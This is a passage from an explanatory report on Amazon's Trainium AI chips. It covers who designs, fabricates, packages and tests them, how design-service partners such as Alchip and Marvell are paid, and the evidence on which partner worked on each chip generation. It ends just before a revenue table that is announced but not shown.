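# Who designs, makes and packages Amazon's Trainium chips, and what that dependence means for supply and for AI governance

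## How a Trainium chip is made and who takes part

Trainium is a family of chips that Amazon designs for training and running artificial intelligence models. The chips are accelerators, which are less flexible than ordinary processors but faster at the matrix arithmetic that makes up most of the work in such models. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, installs the chips in its own data centers and rents out their use. TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) reported that Amazon also plans to sell them directly to customers from late 2027. AWS had deployed more than a million of them by December 2025, according to remarks by its chief executive, Matt Garman, reported in Constellation Research's *AWS launches AI factory service, Trainium 3 with Trainium 4 on deck*. Amazon designs the chips' logic but has no factory that could produce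 them, so it pays other firms for most of the remaining work.

Trainium's designers work at Annapurna Labs. Three veterans of Intel and Broadcom founded it as an Israeli start-up in 2011, and Amazon bought it in 2015 for $350 million, according to *Inside Amazon's stealthy chip lab powering its $8 billion AI bet* (Goldman, 2025). Its early chips for Amazon handled storage and network traffic in the cloud, not AI. Graviton, a general-purpose processor, had arrived by 2018, followed by Inferentia, which runs AI models that are already trained, in 2019 and the first Trainium in 2020. In December 2025 Amazon moved Annapurna out of AWS into an organization that reports directly to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) traces the plan for outside sales to that change.

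Cloud companies design their own chips mostly because Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI accelerators, charges so much for its own. Goldman put the price of Nvidia's chips at up to $40,000 each, so ten thousand of them, a modest number for a large data center, could cost $400 million. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) puts Nvidia's typical gross margin at about 75 percent, which leaves roughly a quarter of the price to cover production. A company that needs hundreds of thousands of accelerators can therefore pay for its own design team and still save money, even if its chip is somewhat slower. In early 2025 analysts told Goldman that Amazon's chips tended to be a generation behind Nvidia's in performance. By December 2026 Xie and colleagues ranked Trainium3 ahead of Nvidia's GB300 in performance per dollar, which is the relevant measure for a company trying to reduce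 its chip costs.

An in-house chip also helps Amazon bargain. AWS remains a very large customer of Nvidia. Garman said on December 1, 2026 that it would deploy two million more Nvidia chips over the next two years (Haranas 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). A buyer on that scale with a working alternative can hold out for better terms, and Patel and colleagues think Amazon has already obtained some. Amazon has confirmed that it is designing Trainium4 to support NVLink Fusion, Nvidia's scheme for letting other companies' chips use its high-speed links. Patel and colleagues believe Nvidia is taking a smaller margin on it than usual. Neither company has published the price, so this is an informed guess.

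### From logic to server

Work begins with front-end design, in which engineers decide what the chip will do and write its logic as code. Annapurna does this for Trainium. Erlichman (2026) visited the group's offices in Austin, Texas, for *Inside the lab where Amazon is taking on Nvidia* and found only design work, with no clean rooms. According to Patel and colleagues, Annapurna licenses Trainium3's SerDes, the circuits that move data on and off the chip at high speed, from Synopsys, a firm that sells design software and ready-made circuit blocks. Nafea Bshara, a cofounder of Annapurna, told Goldman that a new leading-edge AI chip takes 18 to 36 months to deliver. Choosing a supplier at this stage can therefore commit Amazon for years.

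Back-end design turns the logic into a physical layout, which specifies where each of many billions of transistors sits and how the wires run between them. The layout has to meet limits on timing and power and obey the factory's rules about what its machines can print. Many companies hire a design-service partner for this, an outside firm that specializes in preparing customers' designs for a factory. Patel and colleagues name the Taiwanese firm Alchip as the partner for Trainium3 and the American firm Marvell as the partner for Trainium2.

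Tape-out is when the designers hand the finished layout to the factory. The layout is used to make masks, patterned plates through which light prints the chip's layers one at a time. A set of masks fits only one design, and a mistake found after tape-out means new masks for some or all of the layers and usually months of delay. Whoever owns the set also controls orders for that chip. Patel and colleagues report that Trainium3 has two sets, one owned by Alchip and the other by Annapurna.

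Trainium chips are made by TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, at plants in Taiwan, according to Erlichman. TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. It prints many copies of the design onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon 300 millimeters across, and then cuts the wafer into separate pieces called dies. Each generation of manufacturing technology is called a process node. Newer nodes pack transistors more densely and use less power for the same work. Names such as "3 nanometer" are labels for a generation and no longer measure any particular feature of the chip. Amazon confirms that Trainium3 is a 3-nanometer chip. Patel and colleagues report that it uses N3P, a refined version of TSMC's 3-nanometer process, while Trainium2 used the older N5.

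Some dies on every wafer fail. The share that work is called the yield, and it depends heavily on die size because a larger die is more likely to contain a flaw. In the simplest model, the yield is e^(−A×D), where A is the area of the die and D is the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. For a die of 8 square centimeters, an illustrative figure near the largest that a factory can print in one exposure, the yield is about 45 percent at 0.1 defects per square centimeter. At half that defect rate, it is about 67 percent, so the same wafers produce about 50 percent more good dies. Real designs have higher yields than this because they include spare circuits, but their yields also rise as defects fall. This matters for Trainium3 because Patel and colleagues reported in December 2025 that defects on N3P were falling more slowly than expected, and that some chip designers were revising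 their layouts while others waited for the process to improve.

The chip's memory comes from different companies and factories than its compute dies. A large model's parameters do not fit on the compute die, so the accelerator keeps them in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of thin memory dies placed beside the compute die and connected to it by thousands of short wires. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. Patel and colleagues name Samsung as the supplier for Trainium2, and SK Hynix and Micron for Trainium3. Each Trainium3 has 48 memory dies, in four stacks of twelve, for its two compute dies.

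Packaging joins these parts into one component. This step is demanding for accelerators with HBM, because the wiring between compute and memory is much finer than a circuit board allows. TSMC's family of methods for it is called CoWoS. Trainium3 uses the CoWoS-R version, whose wiring layer is an organic film with six layers of copper. Patel and colleagues describe a Trainium3 package as holding two such assemblies, one for each compute die, on a shared base called a substrate, through which the two dies communicate. Amazon counts the whole package as one chip. Yield matters here too, and failures are more expensive than at earlier steps, because a faulty joint can waste a good compute die together with the memory beside it.

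That is one reason for testing twice. Technicians first probe the dies while they are still on the wafer, so that bad ones never reach packaging, and then test the finished packages. Foundries do some of this work and specialist test companies do much of the rest, but the firm that tests Trainium has not been confirmed. Annapurna also runs its own checks. Goldman watched Annapurna's engineers in Austin start up chips on test boards and stress them in full servers. Annapurna keeps monitoring chips after installation and shuts down any that show signs of failing.

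The last step is server assembly. Contract manufacturers known as original design manufacturers, most of them Taiwanese, mount the chips on boards and the boards in racks. Which of them builds Trainium's racks is also unconfirmed, but the design of the racks is well documented. In the air-cooled version that Patel and colleagues expected to dominate in 2026, each tray holds two Trainium3 chips, each rack holds 16 trays, and two racks work as one unit of 64 chips. A liquid-cooled version links 144 chips. Amazon keeps the option of substituting parts at this stage. For example, it can use a Broadcom part if its preferred chip for switching data between accelerators runs short. Amazon cannot swap a compute die this way once the die's layout follows one foundry's rules.

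### The generations

Amazon has announced four numbered generations of Trainium and one variant. In the table, a dash means no figure is given, and "unconfirmed" marks a detail that comes from analysts rather than from Amazon.

| Generation | Year | Process node | Memory per chip | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium1 | 2020 | 7 nm (unconfirmed) | – | Superseded |
| Trainium2 | Unveiled 2023, available December 2024 | N5 (unconfirmed) | 96 GB; HBM3E (unconfirmed) | Generally available |
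| Trainium3 | December 2025 | 3 nm; N3P (unconfirmed) | 144 GB HBM3E | Generally available |
| Trainium3SR | December 2026 | 3 nm for the Trainium3 part; – for the new chip | 144 GB HBM3E on the Trainium3 part; SRAM on the new chip | Limited preview |
| Trainium4 | Planned for the second half of 2027 | – | Twice Trainium3, so 288 GB; HBM4 (unconfirmed) | Previewed, not yet in production |

The weakest entry is Trainium1's node. NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3* mentions "earlier 5 nm and 7 nm nodes" in passing, and matching 7 nm to Trainium1 assumes that the older chip used the older process. Trainium2's 96-gigabyte capacity is calculated from AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025), which gives Trainium3's capacity as 144 gigabytes, one and a half times Trainium2's.

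According to Dotson (2026), in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*, Trainium3SR pairs an ordinary Trainium3 with a new chip that keeps its data in SRAM, fast memory built into the die. It is not a successor to Trainium3. Trainium3 processes the user's prompt and the new chip generates the answer, a step whose speed depends mainly on how quickly data can move out of memory.

Garman said at AWS's annual conference on December 1, 2026 that AWS expects the first Trainium4 servers to be in production in the second half of 2027. Haranas reports that in the same speech Garman promised five times Trainium3's memory bandwidth. A year earlier, Patel and colleagues had given the figure as four times, with eight stacks of HBM4, the next generation of high-bandwidth memory.

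### How far to trust the sources

Much of this supply chain is a trade secret, and the evidence about it falls into three grades. A fact counts as confirmed when a company in a position to know has stated it on the record. Statements in financial filings and on earnings calls carry the most weight, because executives who mislead investors there face legal consequences. Product announcements are dependable on specifications and dates but need careful reading. Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025) reports that the new servers have up to 4.4 times the computing performance of the old ones. However, the largest new server holds 144 chips and the old one 64, so the gain per chip is about twofold. "Available" can also mean available in only a few places. An AWS vice president said in Bloomberg's *Amazon Rushes Out Latest AI Chip to Take On Nvidia, Google* (2025) that Trainium3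 was running in only a few data centers on the day it went on general sale. Companies also rarely volunteer the names of their suppliers.

The main source for those names is the second grade, analyst firms that sell supply-chain data. Patel and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both write for one of these firms, SemiAnalysis, whose articles also advertise its paid models of chip production. Subscribers will notice if such a firm is often wrong, which is a reason to take it seriously, but outsiders can seldom see where a given claim came from. Some claims can be checked against public figures. Patel and colleagues state that each data line of Trainium3's memory runs at 9.6 gigabits per second. An HBM3E stack has 1,024 data lines, so four stacks give 4.9 terabytes per second, the figure AWS published. This match is only mildly reassuring, because an analyst could have worked backwards from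 Amazon's total. It also doesn't support the claims that matter most for the supply chain, such as who owns a set of masks, which have no public figure to check against.

Taiwanese newspapers and trade publications that cite unnamed suppliers make up the third grade. They are often the first to report an order or a shortage. But a supplier usually sees only its own part of the supply chain, and it may benefit from the story, since news of a large Amazon order can raise its share price. Other outlets then repeat the report, so five articles may all be based on one conversation. These reports can at least be checked later, because companies listed in Taiwan must publish their revenue every month, and an order as large as rumored should show up there once the chips ship.

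## What a design-service partner does and how it is paid

Alchip trades on the Taiwan Stock Exchange, so its monthly sales are among the few public signs of Trainium3 production. But they are a poor guide to how much of the chip Alchip designed, because a design-service partner's revenue for the same engineering work can vary many times over depending on who buys the finished silicon.

### From code to layout

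Back-end design starts when Annapurna hands over the chip's logic as code. In synthesis, software translates that code into a list of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits for a given manufacturing process, and the connections between them. The partner needs stable code from the customer and a set of constraints, chiefly the clock speed the chip must reach, but both tend to arrive unfinished. If the customer rewrites a block late, the partner has to repeat synthesis and much of the work after it. If the constraints are wrong, the software optimizes the wrong parts of the circuit, and weeks can pass before anyone notices.

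Engineers next draw up the floorplan, which sets where the large blocks go, including the matrix engines, the on-chip memories and the interfaces. The memory interfaces have to face the HBM stacks, and the other input and output circuits usually also sit along the edges of the die. The customer has to say which blocks exchange the most data. A poor floorplan forces too many wires through a narrow strip or makes signals travel too far. Accelerators like Trainium3 are exposed to the distance problem because, as Patel and colleagues note, they have very long connections across the die.

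Placement software then finds a position for every standard cell, keeping connected cells close together where it can. Engineers also build two networks that reach the whole die, one for power and one for the clock signal. When many circuits switch at once, the voltage drops and the circuits slow down, and a matrix engine may start thousands of multiplications in one clock cycle. To size the power network, the partner needs the customer's records of how busy each block is while running real models. If those records come from a light workload, the chip can pass every simulation and then fail on a heavy training job. The clock signal is a regular pulse that triggers the chip's registers (its smallest stores of data) to take in new values, and it has to reach all of them at nearly the same instant.

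Routing draws the remaining wires through a dozen or more layers of metal. Patel and colleagues put the finest wire spacing on N3P in the low 20s of nanometers, where small flaws in the wires and the vertical links between layers become a serious timing problem. The customer supplies little at this point, but if the wires do not fit, it may have to accept a larger die or a smaller memory.

Timing closure means changing the layout until every signal arrives when it should. For a signal traveling from one register to the next, two conditions must hold:

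- launch delay + path delay + setup time ≤ clock period + skew
- launch delay + path delay ≥ hold time + skew

Launch delay is the time the first register takes to output its value, and path delay is the time the signal spends in the logic and wires. Setup time is how early the signal must reach the second register before the clock pulse, and hold time is how long the old value must stay in place after it. Skew is how much later the pulse reaches the second register than the first. At one gigahertz, the clock period is 1,000 picoseconds. A chip that fails the first condition, for setup, still works at a lower speed, which the customer may accept. The second condition, for hold, does not include the clock period, so slowing the chip down cannot fix a failure, and the repair may need new masks. Engineers must satisfy both conditions across the whole range of temperature, voltage and manufacturing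 variation. Moving a few cells to fix one path often breaks another nearby, and schedules commonly slip at this stage. Sometimes the customer has to change the logic or accept a slower clock.

In physical verification, software checks the layout against the factory's rules and the list of cells, and checks that list against the customer's code. A layout that accurately reproduces a mistake in the code passes all these checks, so Annapurna has to catch such mistakes earlier, in simulation.

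The partner designs the package at the same time. It lays out the wiring between the compute die and its memory, and the substrate underneath, using the customer's figures for power, cooling and board connections. Patel and colleagues describe a Trainium3 substrate with twenty built-up layers, and thousands of tiny passive components in the wiring layer that help keep the voltage steady. Packages fail when signals interfere with each other or when materials that expand at different rates warp. Patel and colleagues report that Marvell had trouble designing the wiring layer for Trainium2, and that Alchip had to help produce a workable one.

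Before tape-out, engineers review the mask data layer by layer. The first chips come back months later, and engineers begin bring-up, in which they power the chips on, load software and look for faults. The customer has to provide the boards, the firmware and people who know the logic, since any of these can cause a failure. Matt Murphy, Marvell's chief executive, told analysts in 2025 that its main custom accelerator had gone into volume production with A0 silicon, the usual name for the first version of a chip. The Next Platform's *Marvell Is Saved By The AI Boom, But Every Deal Is Tough* identifies that accelerator as Trainium2. Patel and colleagues complain that Trainium2 took far too long to develop. Both accounts can be true, because a chip's first version can work even if the design took a long time or the packaging went badly.

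The partner keeps working on yield during production. It looks for patterns among the failed dies, refines the tests and may propose layout changes, while the customer decides which imperfect chips to accept. Patel and colleagues mention that N3P has a problem with leakage, the current that passes through switched-off transistors, as well as a slow-falling defect rate. They warn that fixing the leakage can delay products.

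### Licensed blocks

No one designs a whole accelerator from scratch. Some circuits take specialists years to perfect, so chip designers license them as finished blocks from firms such as Synopsys, for an upfront fee, a royalty on each chip, or both. One example is Trainium3's SerDes, the circuitry that sends and receives data over its PCIe links. PCIe is a standard for fast connections inside a server, and Amazon uses it to link its accelerators together. According to Patel and colleagues, each Trainium3 has 144 active lanes for these links, each running at 64 gigabits per second, for a total of about 1.15 terabytes per second in each direction.

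A SerDes is partly analog, so it depends on the exact electrical behavior of the transistors. A version made for N5 will not work on N3P without redesign. It usually comes as a fixed layout with strict rules about what can be placed near it, so the partner has to arrange the floorplan around it. A SerDes that passed its tests alone can still fail beside an electrically noisy matrix engine.

Who owns these blocks affects how easily a customer can change partners. Marvell has its own SerDes and on-chip memory designs, and a customer that builds a chip around them has to replace them or keep paying for them if it leaves. Synopsys licenses its blocks widely, so Annapurna could use the same SerDes with another partner. Patel and colleagues suspect that Trainium3 inherited some interface circuits from Marvell's work on Trainium2, but not enough to matter.

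### Fees, turnkey supply and direct purchase

The simplest payment is a one-off engineering fee, known as non-recurring engineering (NRE). The customer usually pays it in installments at milestones such as tape-out. Under turnkey supply, the partner also orders the wafers, packaging and testing in its own name and sells the customer finished chips at a markup. Alternatively, the customer owns the masks and pays TSMC directly for wafers, and the partner earns only its engineering fee and perhaps a small payment per chip.

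The numbers in this example are invented. A customer wants one million chips that cost $2,000 each to make, package and test. The partner spends $60 million on the design work and charges $100 million for it. Under turnkey supply, the partner charges $400 above cost for each chip.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Partner's revenue | Partner's gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering fee only; customer buys all the chips from the factory | $100 million | $40 million | 40% |
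| Engineering fee plus $50 per chip; customer buys all the chips from the factory | $150 million | $90 million | 60% |
| Engineering fee plus turnkey supply of all the chips | $2,500 million | $440 million | 18% |
| Engineering fee plus turnkey supply of 300,000 chips; customer buys the other 700,000 | $820 million | $160 million | 20% |

The design work is the same in every row. Turnkey supply of all the chips brings in 25 times the revenue of the fee alone and 11 times the gross profit, at less than half the gross margin. It also ties up about $500 million of the partner's cash at any time, assuming production runs evenly over a year and the partner pays the factory 90 days before the customer pays the partner. Depending on the contract, the partner may also have to absorb the cost of a bad batch.

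Alchip's results have followed this pattern. For 2023, Alchip reported that production sales brought in 70 to 80 percent of its revenue and engineering fees the rest. Then it missed a product generation at its largest customer, and shipments shrank. Alchip (2026) put revenue for the last quarter of 2025 at $152.7 million, down 62 percent from $404.1 million a year earlier. Operating income fell only 28 percent, from $54.3 million to $39.1 million. Quartr's *Alchip Technologies (3661) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026), a digest of the company's call and slides, reports that engineering fees made up more than half of revenue in that quarter. Gross margin rose from 23 percent at the start of 2025 to 42 percent at the end, and Quartr gives 50 percent for the first quarter of 2026. Growth in automotive chips contributed to that last figure, so the change in how Alchip's AI customers paid does not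 explain the whole rise.

Marvell shares engineering costs with its customers and records their contributions as a reduction in its own operating expenses, according to Quartr's *Marvell Technology (MRVL) Investor Update summary* (2026). Alchip counts such fees as revenue, so the two firms' sales of custom chips are a poor measure of which did more of the design.

### Anita and Mariana

Trainium3 combines turnkey supply with direct purchase. Its two mask sets come from separate tape-outs, which Patel and colleagues call Anita and Mariana. Alchip owns the Anita masks and Annapurna owns the Mariana masks, and each company buys the components for the chips made from its own set. Most of the volume is Mariana. Alchip did about as much design work on Mariana as on Anita, but Patel and colleagues expect it to earn less revenue from Mariana.

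The last row of the table roughly models this split, although its 30 percent turnkey share is invented. In that row, the partner lays out every chip and collects a third of the revenue it would have had from supplying them all. Amazon saves the $400 markup on 700,000 chips, or $280 million, which would pay for a second set of masks several times over. Keeping Anita as well may give Amazon access to wafers that TSMC has set aside for Alchip, though this is a guess about its motive.

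Alchip's limited public statements fit this account. Its chairman, Johnny Shen, told shareholders and reporters in May 2026 that the company had won back a major North American customer and would ramp up production of a new 3-nanometer accelerator for it from June. Shen did not name the customer, which the Taipei Times (2026) takes to be Amazon. He also called close ties with TSMC vital to meeting the customer's demand. A firm that only drew layouts would have little reason to worry about those ties, so Alchip probably buys the wafers for at least some of these chips. Management expected gross margin to fall in the second quarter, when production was due to start, as it would with turnkey sales.

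None of this tests the claim about Mariana, because Mariana would add little to Alchip's accounts beyond engineering fees. Estimating Trainium3 output by dividing Alchip's sales by a price per chip will therefore count the Anita chips but miss most of the total.

### Who needs whom

The firms that help design Trainium appear to make little profit from it. Patel and colleagues write that Amazon bargains hard and leaves its suppliers much less profit than Broadcom gets from its custom-chip deals. The Next Platform's *Custom Compute Engine Biz Growing More Than Marvell Ever Hoped* takes a similar view of Marvell, arguing that Amazon and Microsoft pay it little for help with their processors but make up for it by buying other Marvell products at better margins. Custom AI accelerators for all customers brought Marvell about $1.5 billion in its 2026 fiscal year, but the article attributes the growth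 in Marvell's profits to optical parts. Marvell does not report profit by product, so this is the writer's interpretation of its results.

Broadcom's best-known custom-chip customer is Google, whose TPU accelerators it helps design. The two companies have not published their terms, and opinions differ on how well they pay Broadcom. The Next Platform believes that Broadcom, too, earns its best margins on the networking and storage chips that custom-chip customers also buy.

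A partner still has some hold on its customer. "Once you're in, you're in pole position for the next design," Murphy told investors at an event that Converge Digest covered. That hold comes mostly from the partner's staff. Engineers who have closed timing on one generation know which blocks caused trouble and have the scripts that fixed them. The generations also overlap, so a customer often has to pick its next partner before it knows how well the current chip will turn out. In spring 2025, with Trainium2 in production, Murphy said that Marvell was already engaged on the next chip and was helping to define the one after that.

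A leading design-service partner can still lose the next contract, as Alchip did when it missed a generation. Its largest customer accounted for 60 percent of revenue in 2024, or nearly $1 billion. In 2025 no customer accounted for more than 18 percent, or about $180 million, so sales to that customer fell by at least $800 million. Patel and colleagues report that Marvell in turn lost the back-end work on Trainium3 to Alchip, though The Next Platform disputes that Marvell lost its place in the program.

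A partner can also keep a customer by reserving factory capacity that the customer needs. Marvell told analysts in 2025 that it had secured 3-nanometer wafers and advanced packaging for its lead customer's next chip, and Shen said 3-nanometer supply might be tighter than memory supply. Reserved capacity gives a partner the most power over a customer too small to get its own allocation from TSMC. If Amazon already buys most of its Trainium3 components directly, as Patel and colleagues report, it is not such a customer.

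Amazon is best protected for the chip it already has. Annapurna owns the Mariana masks, so it could keep ordering Trainium3 even if it fell out with Alchip. The masks would be much less useful for the next generation, because a new partner would need the design files and months to learn them. Newer techniques may also give partners back some bargaining power. Alchip has made a test chip for stacking dies on top of one another, and Semicon Leaders Asia's *Alchip's 3DIC Validation Paves Way for 2nm–3nm Stacked Architectures* (2025) notes that proven blocks for such designs are hard to find. A partner that has these blocks could ask for better terms than a partner that only does layout.

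Amazon has also used its orders to obtain stakes in its suppliers. Yang and Wu report in *What are the implications for Amazon purchasing minor share in Alchip?* that Amazon bought about 0.3 percent of Alchip for $16 million in an earlier share sale. In May 2026 it subscribed to another 557,325 shares for about $75 million, which is less than 1 percent of the company, going by Alchip's reported earnings per share. The stake gives Amazon no control, but if Amazon's orders push up Alchip's share price, Amazon recovers a little of what it pays.

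Amazon got more from Qualcomm, an American chip designer best known for phone processors. In September 2026 the two companies announced that they would develop several generations of custom chips for AI inference, the running of trained models. Qualcomm granted Amazon warrants, which are rights to buy stock at a set price, on 25 million shares worth about $4 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Qualcomm hands Amazon $4B of warrants to build custom silicon for AWS*, reports that the warrants take effect as Amazon buys up to $60 billion of chips. They are worth less than the shares because Amazon still has to pay the set price. If that price is close to the market price at signing and Qualcomm's stock then doubles, Amazon would gain about $4 billion, equal to a discount of nearly 7 percent on the full $60 billion.

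Qualcomm's announcement (2026) does not mention Trainium, and the work may lead to a separate product. The deal still gives Amazon an alternative when it negotiates with Alchip and Marvell. In May, four months before Amazon signed with Qualcomm, Shen argued that customers have a reason to prefer Alchip because it is neutral, while Qualcomm and the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek sell chips under their own brands.

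## Which partner worked on which generation

Most likely, Alchip did the back-end design of the first Trainium, Marvell did it for Trainium2, and Alchip then won Trainium3 and the lead on Trainium4. Executives at both firms discuss their large customers without naming them, so much of the evidence comes from matching a remark or a revenue figure to a chip.

| Generation | Most likely back-end partner | Main evidence | Strength |
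|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium1 and Inferentia2 | Alchip | Inference from its customers, process node and later sales | Moderate |
| Trainium2 | Marvell, with help from Alchip on the package | Analysts' reports and both firms' sales | Strong |
| Trainium3 | Alchip | Analysts' reports, Alchip's forecasts and its later sales | Strong on Alchip's role, weak on whether Marvell kept a part |
| Trainium4 | Alchip, with other firms involved | One analyst firm's report and Taiwanese press reports | Moderate |

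### Trainium1 and Inferentia2

Trainium1 closely resembles Inferentia2, the second generation of Amazon's inference chip. According to AWS's technical documentation, both chips have two cores of the same design and 32 gigabytes of HBM. Laying out one chip would have done much of the work for the other, so the same partner probably handled both.

Alchip is usually suggested as Amazon's partner on Trainium1. Amazon had been named as an Alchip customer by 2023, and Alchip was then earning revenue from AI chips made on TSMC's 7-nanometer process, which Trainium1 probably used. This doesn't establish that Alchip worked on Trainium1, because Amazon designs several kinds of processor and other companies were also ordering 7-nanometer AI chips.

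Alchip's later sales strengthen the case. When Shen announced the return of a top customer whose product generation Alchip had missed, the Taipei Times assumed the customer was Amazon. If it was, the missed generation must be Trainium2, and the nearly $1 billion the customer paid Alchip in 2024 must have been for older Amazon chips. Trainium1 and Inferentia2 are the most likely to account for that much.

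The customer's identity is the weakest part of the evidence because Alchip has not confirmed it. Amazon's early purchase of Alchip shares makes it more plausible that Amazon is the customer, but doesn't link Alchip to any particular chip.

### Trainium2

Patel and colleagues say that Marvell designed Trainium2. They presumably mean the physical layout and the package, since Annapurna writes the logic of Amazon's chips. The Next Platform also identified Marvell's main custom accelerator as Trainium2.

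Marvell itself has confirmed a broader relationship. In the week that Trainium2 became generally available, Marvell (2024) announced a five-year agreement with AWS that it called "multi-generational." The announcement lists these products:

- custom AI products
- optical signal processors, which clean up data sent through fiber
- signal processors for active electrical cables, which are copper cables with chips in their plugs
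- PCIe retimers, which refresh signals on the links inside a server
- optical modules that connect one data center to another
- Ethernet switch chips

Only the first item could include Trainium, which the announcement never names. The rest are networking parts. The published terms don't give AWS an exclusive supplier or guarantee Marvell any volume. Marvell also agreed to run its chip-design software on AWS's cloud.

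"Multi-generational" describes Marvell's agreement with Amazon as a whole, so several generations of cable chips would satisfy it. Although the five years end in late 2029, well after the planned start of Trainium4, Amazon could give Trainium3 and Trainium4 to another firm and still keep to everything Marvell announced. The announcement also refers to the "supply" of custom AI products, which suggests that Marvell sells finished chips as well as engineering work.

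The public dates partly support the complaint that Trainium2 took too long. Amazon unveiled the chip in November 2023 and made it generally available about a year later. By then TSMC had been producing chips on N5 for more than four years, so the manufacturing process probably didn't cause the delay. The dates don't show how much of the delay was due to Marvell and how much to Annapurna, since late changes to the logic or unfinished software would have delayed the chip in the same way. Marvell was also not to blame for every weakness of the finished chip. Patel and colleagues attribute its slow memory to Samsung, whose parts ran at 5.7 gigabits per second on each data line.

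The accusation about the faulty wiring layer is more specific. The package designer lays out this layer, so a fault in it is a design failure unless the factory departed from its own rules. If Alchip did have to step in, as Patel and colleagues report, Marvell fell short on work that was clearly its responsibility.

The repair may also have helped Alchip win the work on Trainium3. Trainium3's package has the same layout as Trainium2's, so Alchip had already practiced on it. Amazon had also seen both firms work on the same problem. Only one analyst firm has reported the repair, and neither Marvell nor Alchip has confirmed it.

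Revenue is better evidence of who supplied Trainium2. In The Next Platform's model, Marvell's sales of custom AI accelerators were $413 million in fiscal 2024, $780 million in fiscal 2025 and $1,471 million in fiscal 2026. Marvell's fiscal 2026 ended on January 31, 2026, so it nearly matches calendar 2025. In that year, Marvell's accelerator sales rose by about $690 million, while Alchip's sales to its former top customer fell by at least $800 million. We would expect this if Amazon stopped buying older chips from Alchip and started buying Trainium2 from Marvell.

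The two amounts may be less closely related than they look, because Marvell also works on accelerators for other companies, including Microsoft, and the model's figures for the earlier years are estimates. In the transcript in AllMind's *Q4 2026 Marvell Technology Inc Earnings Call*, Marvell's management gave the total of about $1.5 billion for fiscal 2026 and said that the custom business as a whole had doubled. The direction of the change is therefore clear, though its exact size is uncertain.

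### The contest for Trainium3

Amazon chose between two designs for Trainium3, according to Patel and colleagues. Marvell proposed moving the input and output circuits onto a separate small die, known as a chiplet. Alchip's design, which Amazon picked, kept them on the same die as the matrix engines, as in Trainium2. The Trainium3 package still holds two compute dies, each with its own input and output circuits.

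Marvell's approach had advantages. Input and output circuits shrink much less than logic on a newer node, so they take up expensive 3-nanometer silicon for little benefit. Removing them also makes the compute die smaller, which improves its yield. Suppose they occupy 15 percent (an invented figure) of an 8-square-centimeter die. At 0.1 defects per square centimeter, the simple yield formula gives 45 percent for the full die and 51 percent for the reduced one. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer would produce about a third more good compute dies. That would have been a large benefit on a process whose defect rate was falling slowly.

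Chiplets add work later, in production, because they have to be made, tested and joined to the compute dies. The links between the chiplets and the dies also use power. If 98 percent of joints work and a package needs two, about 4 percent of packages fail, and the memory in them is lost too. Amazon might also have become more dependent on Marvell, which would presumably have put its own high-speed link circuits on the chiplet in place of Synopsys's.

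Patel and colleagues attribute Marvell's loss to its poor execution on Trainium2, not to any of these trade-offs. The result is therefore weak evidence about which design was better, and Marvell could win a later contest if Amazon regained confidence in it.

Marvell's public statements are hard to reconcile with a complete loss. In 2025 the company discussed its lead customer's next accelerator and the 3-nanometer capacity secured for it, and later said that it had purchase orders for the chip. Futurum's *Marvell Q3 FY 2026 Posts Record Revenue, Higher Data Center Outlook* (2025), published on the same day as Patel and colleagues' account, also describes Marvell as having a clearer view of its future orders. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, has described Trainium3 as jointly developed, with no outright winner.

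Some of this conflict is only apparent. According to Patel and colleagues, Marvell worked on a version of Trainium3 that Amazon later rejected, so Murphy could truthfully have said in the spring of 2025 that Marvell was engaged on the chip. Marvell would have needed 3-nanometer capacity for its version and could have reserved it before Amazon chose. An observer who saw two firms working on Trainium3 at once might well call it joint development. The purchase orders are harder to explain, because a customer doesn't normally order chips in volume from a design it has rejected.

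In December 2025 an analyst at Benchmark, an American brokerage, downgraded Marvell's stock after concluding that the company had lost both Trainium3 and Trainium4 to Alchip. The analyst reversed the downgrade in March 2026. The reversal is weak evidence about who designed Trainium3, because a rating is an opinion about a share price. By then Marvell was forecasting that its custom accelerator revenue would grow from $1.5 billion by at least 20 percent in fiscal 2027 and double in fiscal 2028, which works out to at least $1.8 billion and then $3.6 billion. That growth could justify buying the stock regardless of who designed the chip.

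One suggested way to reconcile the two sides is that Marvell's orders were for an intermediate chip, nicknamed "Trainium2.5," while Alchip had Trainium3 itself. Amazon has announced no such chip, but that is weaker evidence against this than it may seem, because Amazon evidently does develop accelerators outside the numbered series. It kept one of them, Trainium3SR, quiet until December 2026, although Xie and colleagues say they had described it to their paying subscribers in early October.

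There are better reasons to doubt an intermediate chip. A second 3-nanometer accelerator would need its own layout, masks and testing, even though Trainium3 would soon overtake it. Patel and colleagues' detailed list of servers for the two generations includes nothing between Trainium2 and Trainium3, but it shows Trainium3 going into both the older Trainium2-type racks and the new ones. A supplier who saw new chips headed for old racks might have called the combination "2.5," and the nickname would then not help explain Marvell's orders. This is a guess about where the name came from, but it doesn't require an undisclosed chip.

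Two readings fit all the statements. In one, Alchip has Trainium3 and Marvell has a smaller 3-nanometer job for Amazon, which could be an intermediate chip or a component used alongside Trainium. In the other, Marvell's orders come from a different company, and it is wrong to assume that Amazon is still its lead customer. The second reading is harder to reconcile with Marvell's description of the chip as the successor to one that The Next Platform identified as Trainium2, but Marvell never confirmed that identification.

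A third possibility is that Marvell is the main supplier of Trainium3. This fits Marvell's remarks well but almost none of the other evidence. It would leave no good explanation for the large 3-nanometer accelerator that Alchip began producing in 2026 for a returning North American customer.

### Revenue as a test

Alchip's accounts provide a fairly strict test because its management made a prediction in advance. If Alchip had missed Trainium2 and won Trainium3, its sales should have fallen through 2025 and recovered when Trainium3 production began. The table shows its revenue from the start of 2025. The first figure is calculated from the 58.5 percent annual decline given in BriefGlance's *Alchip Technologies Posts Mixed Q1 2026 Results*, and the last is a minimum, as explained below.

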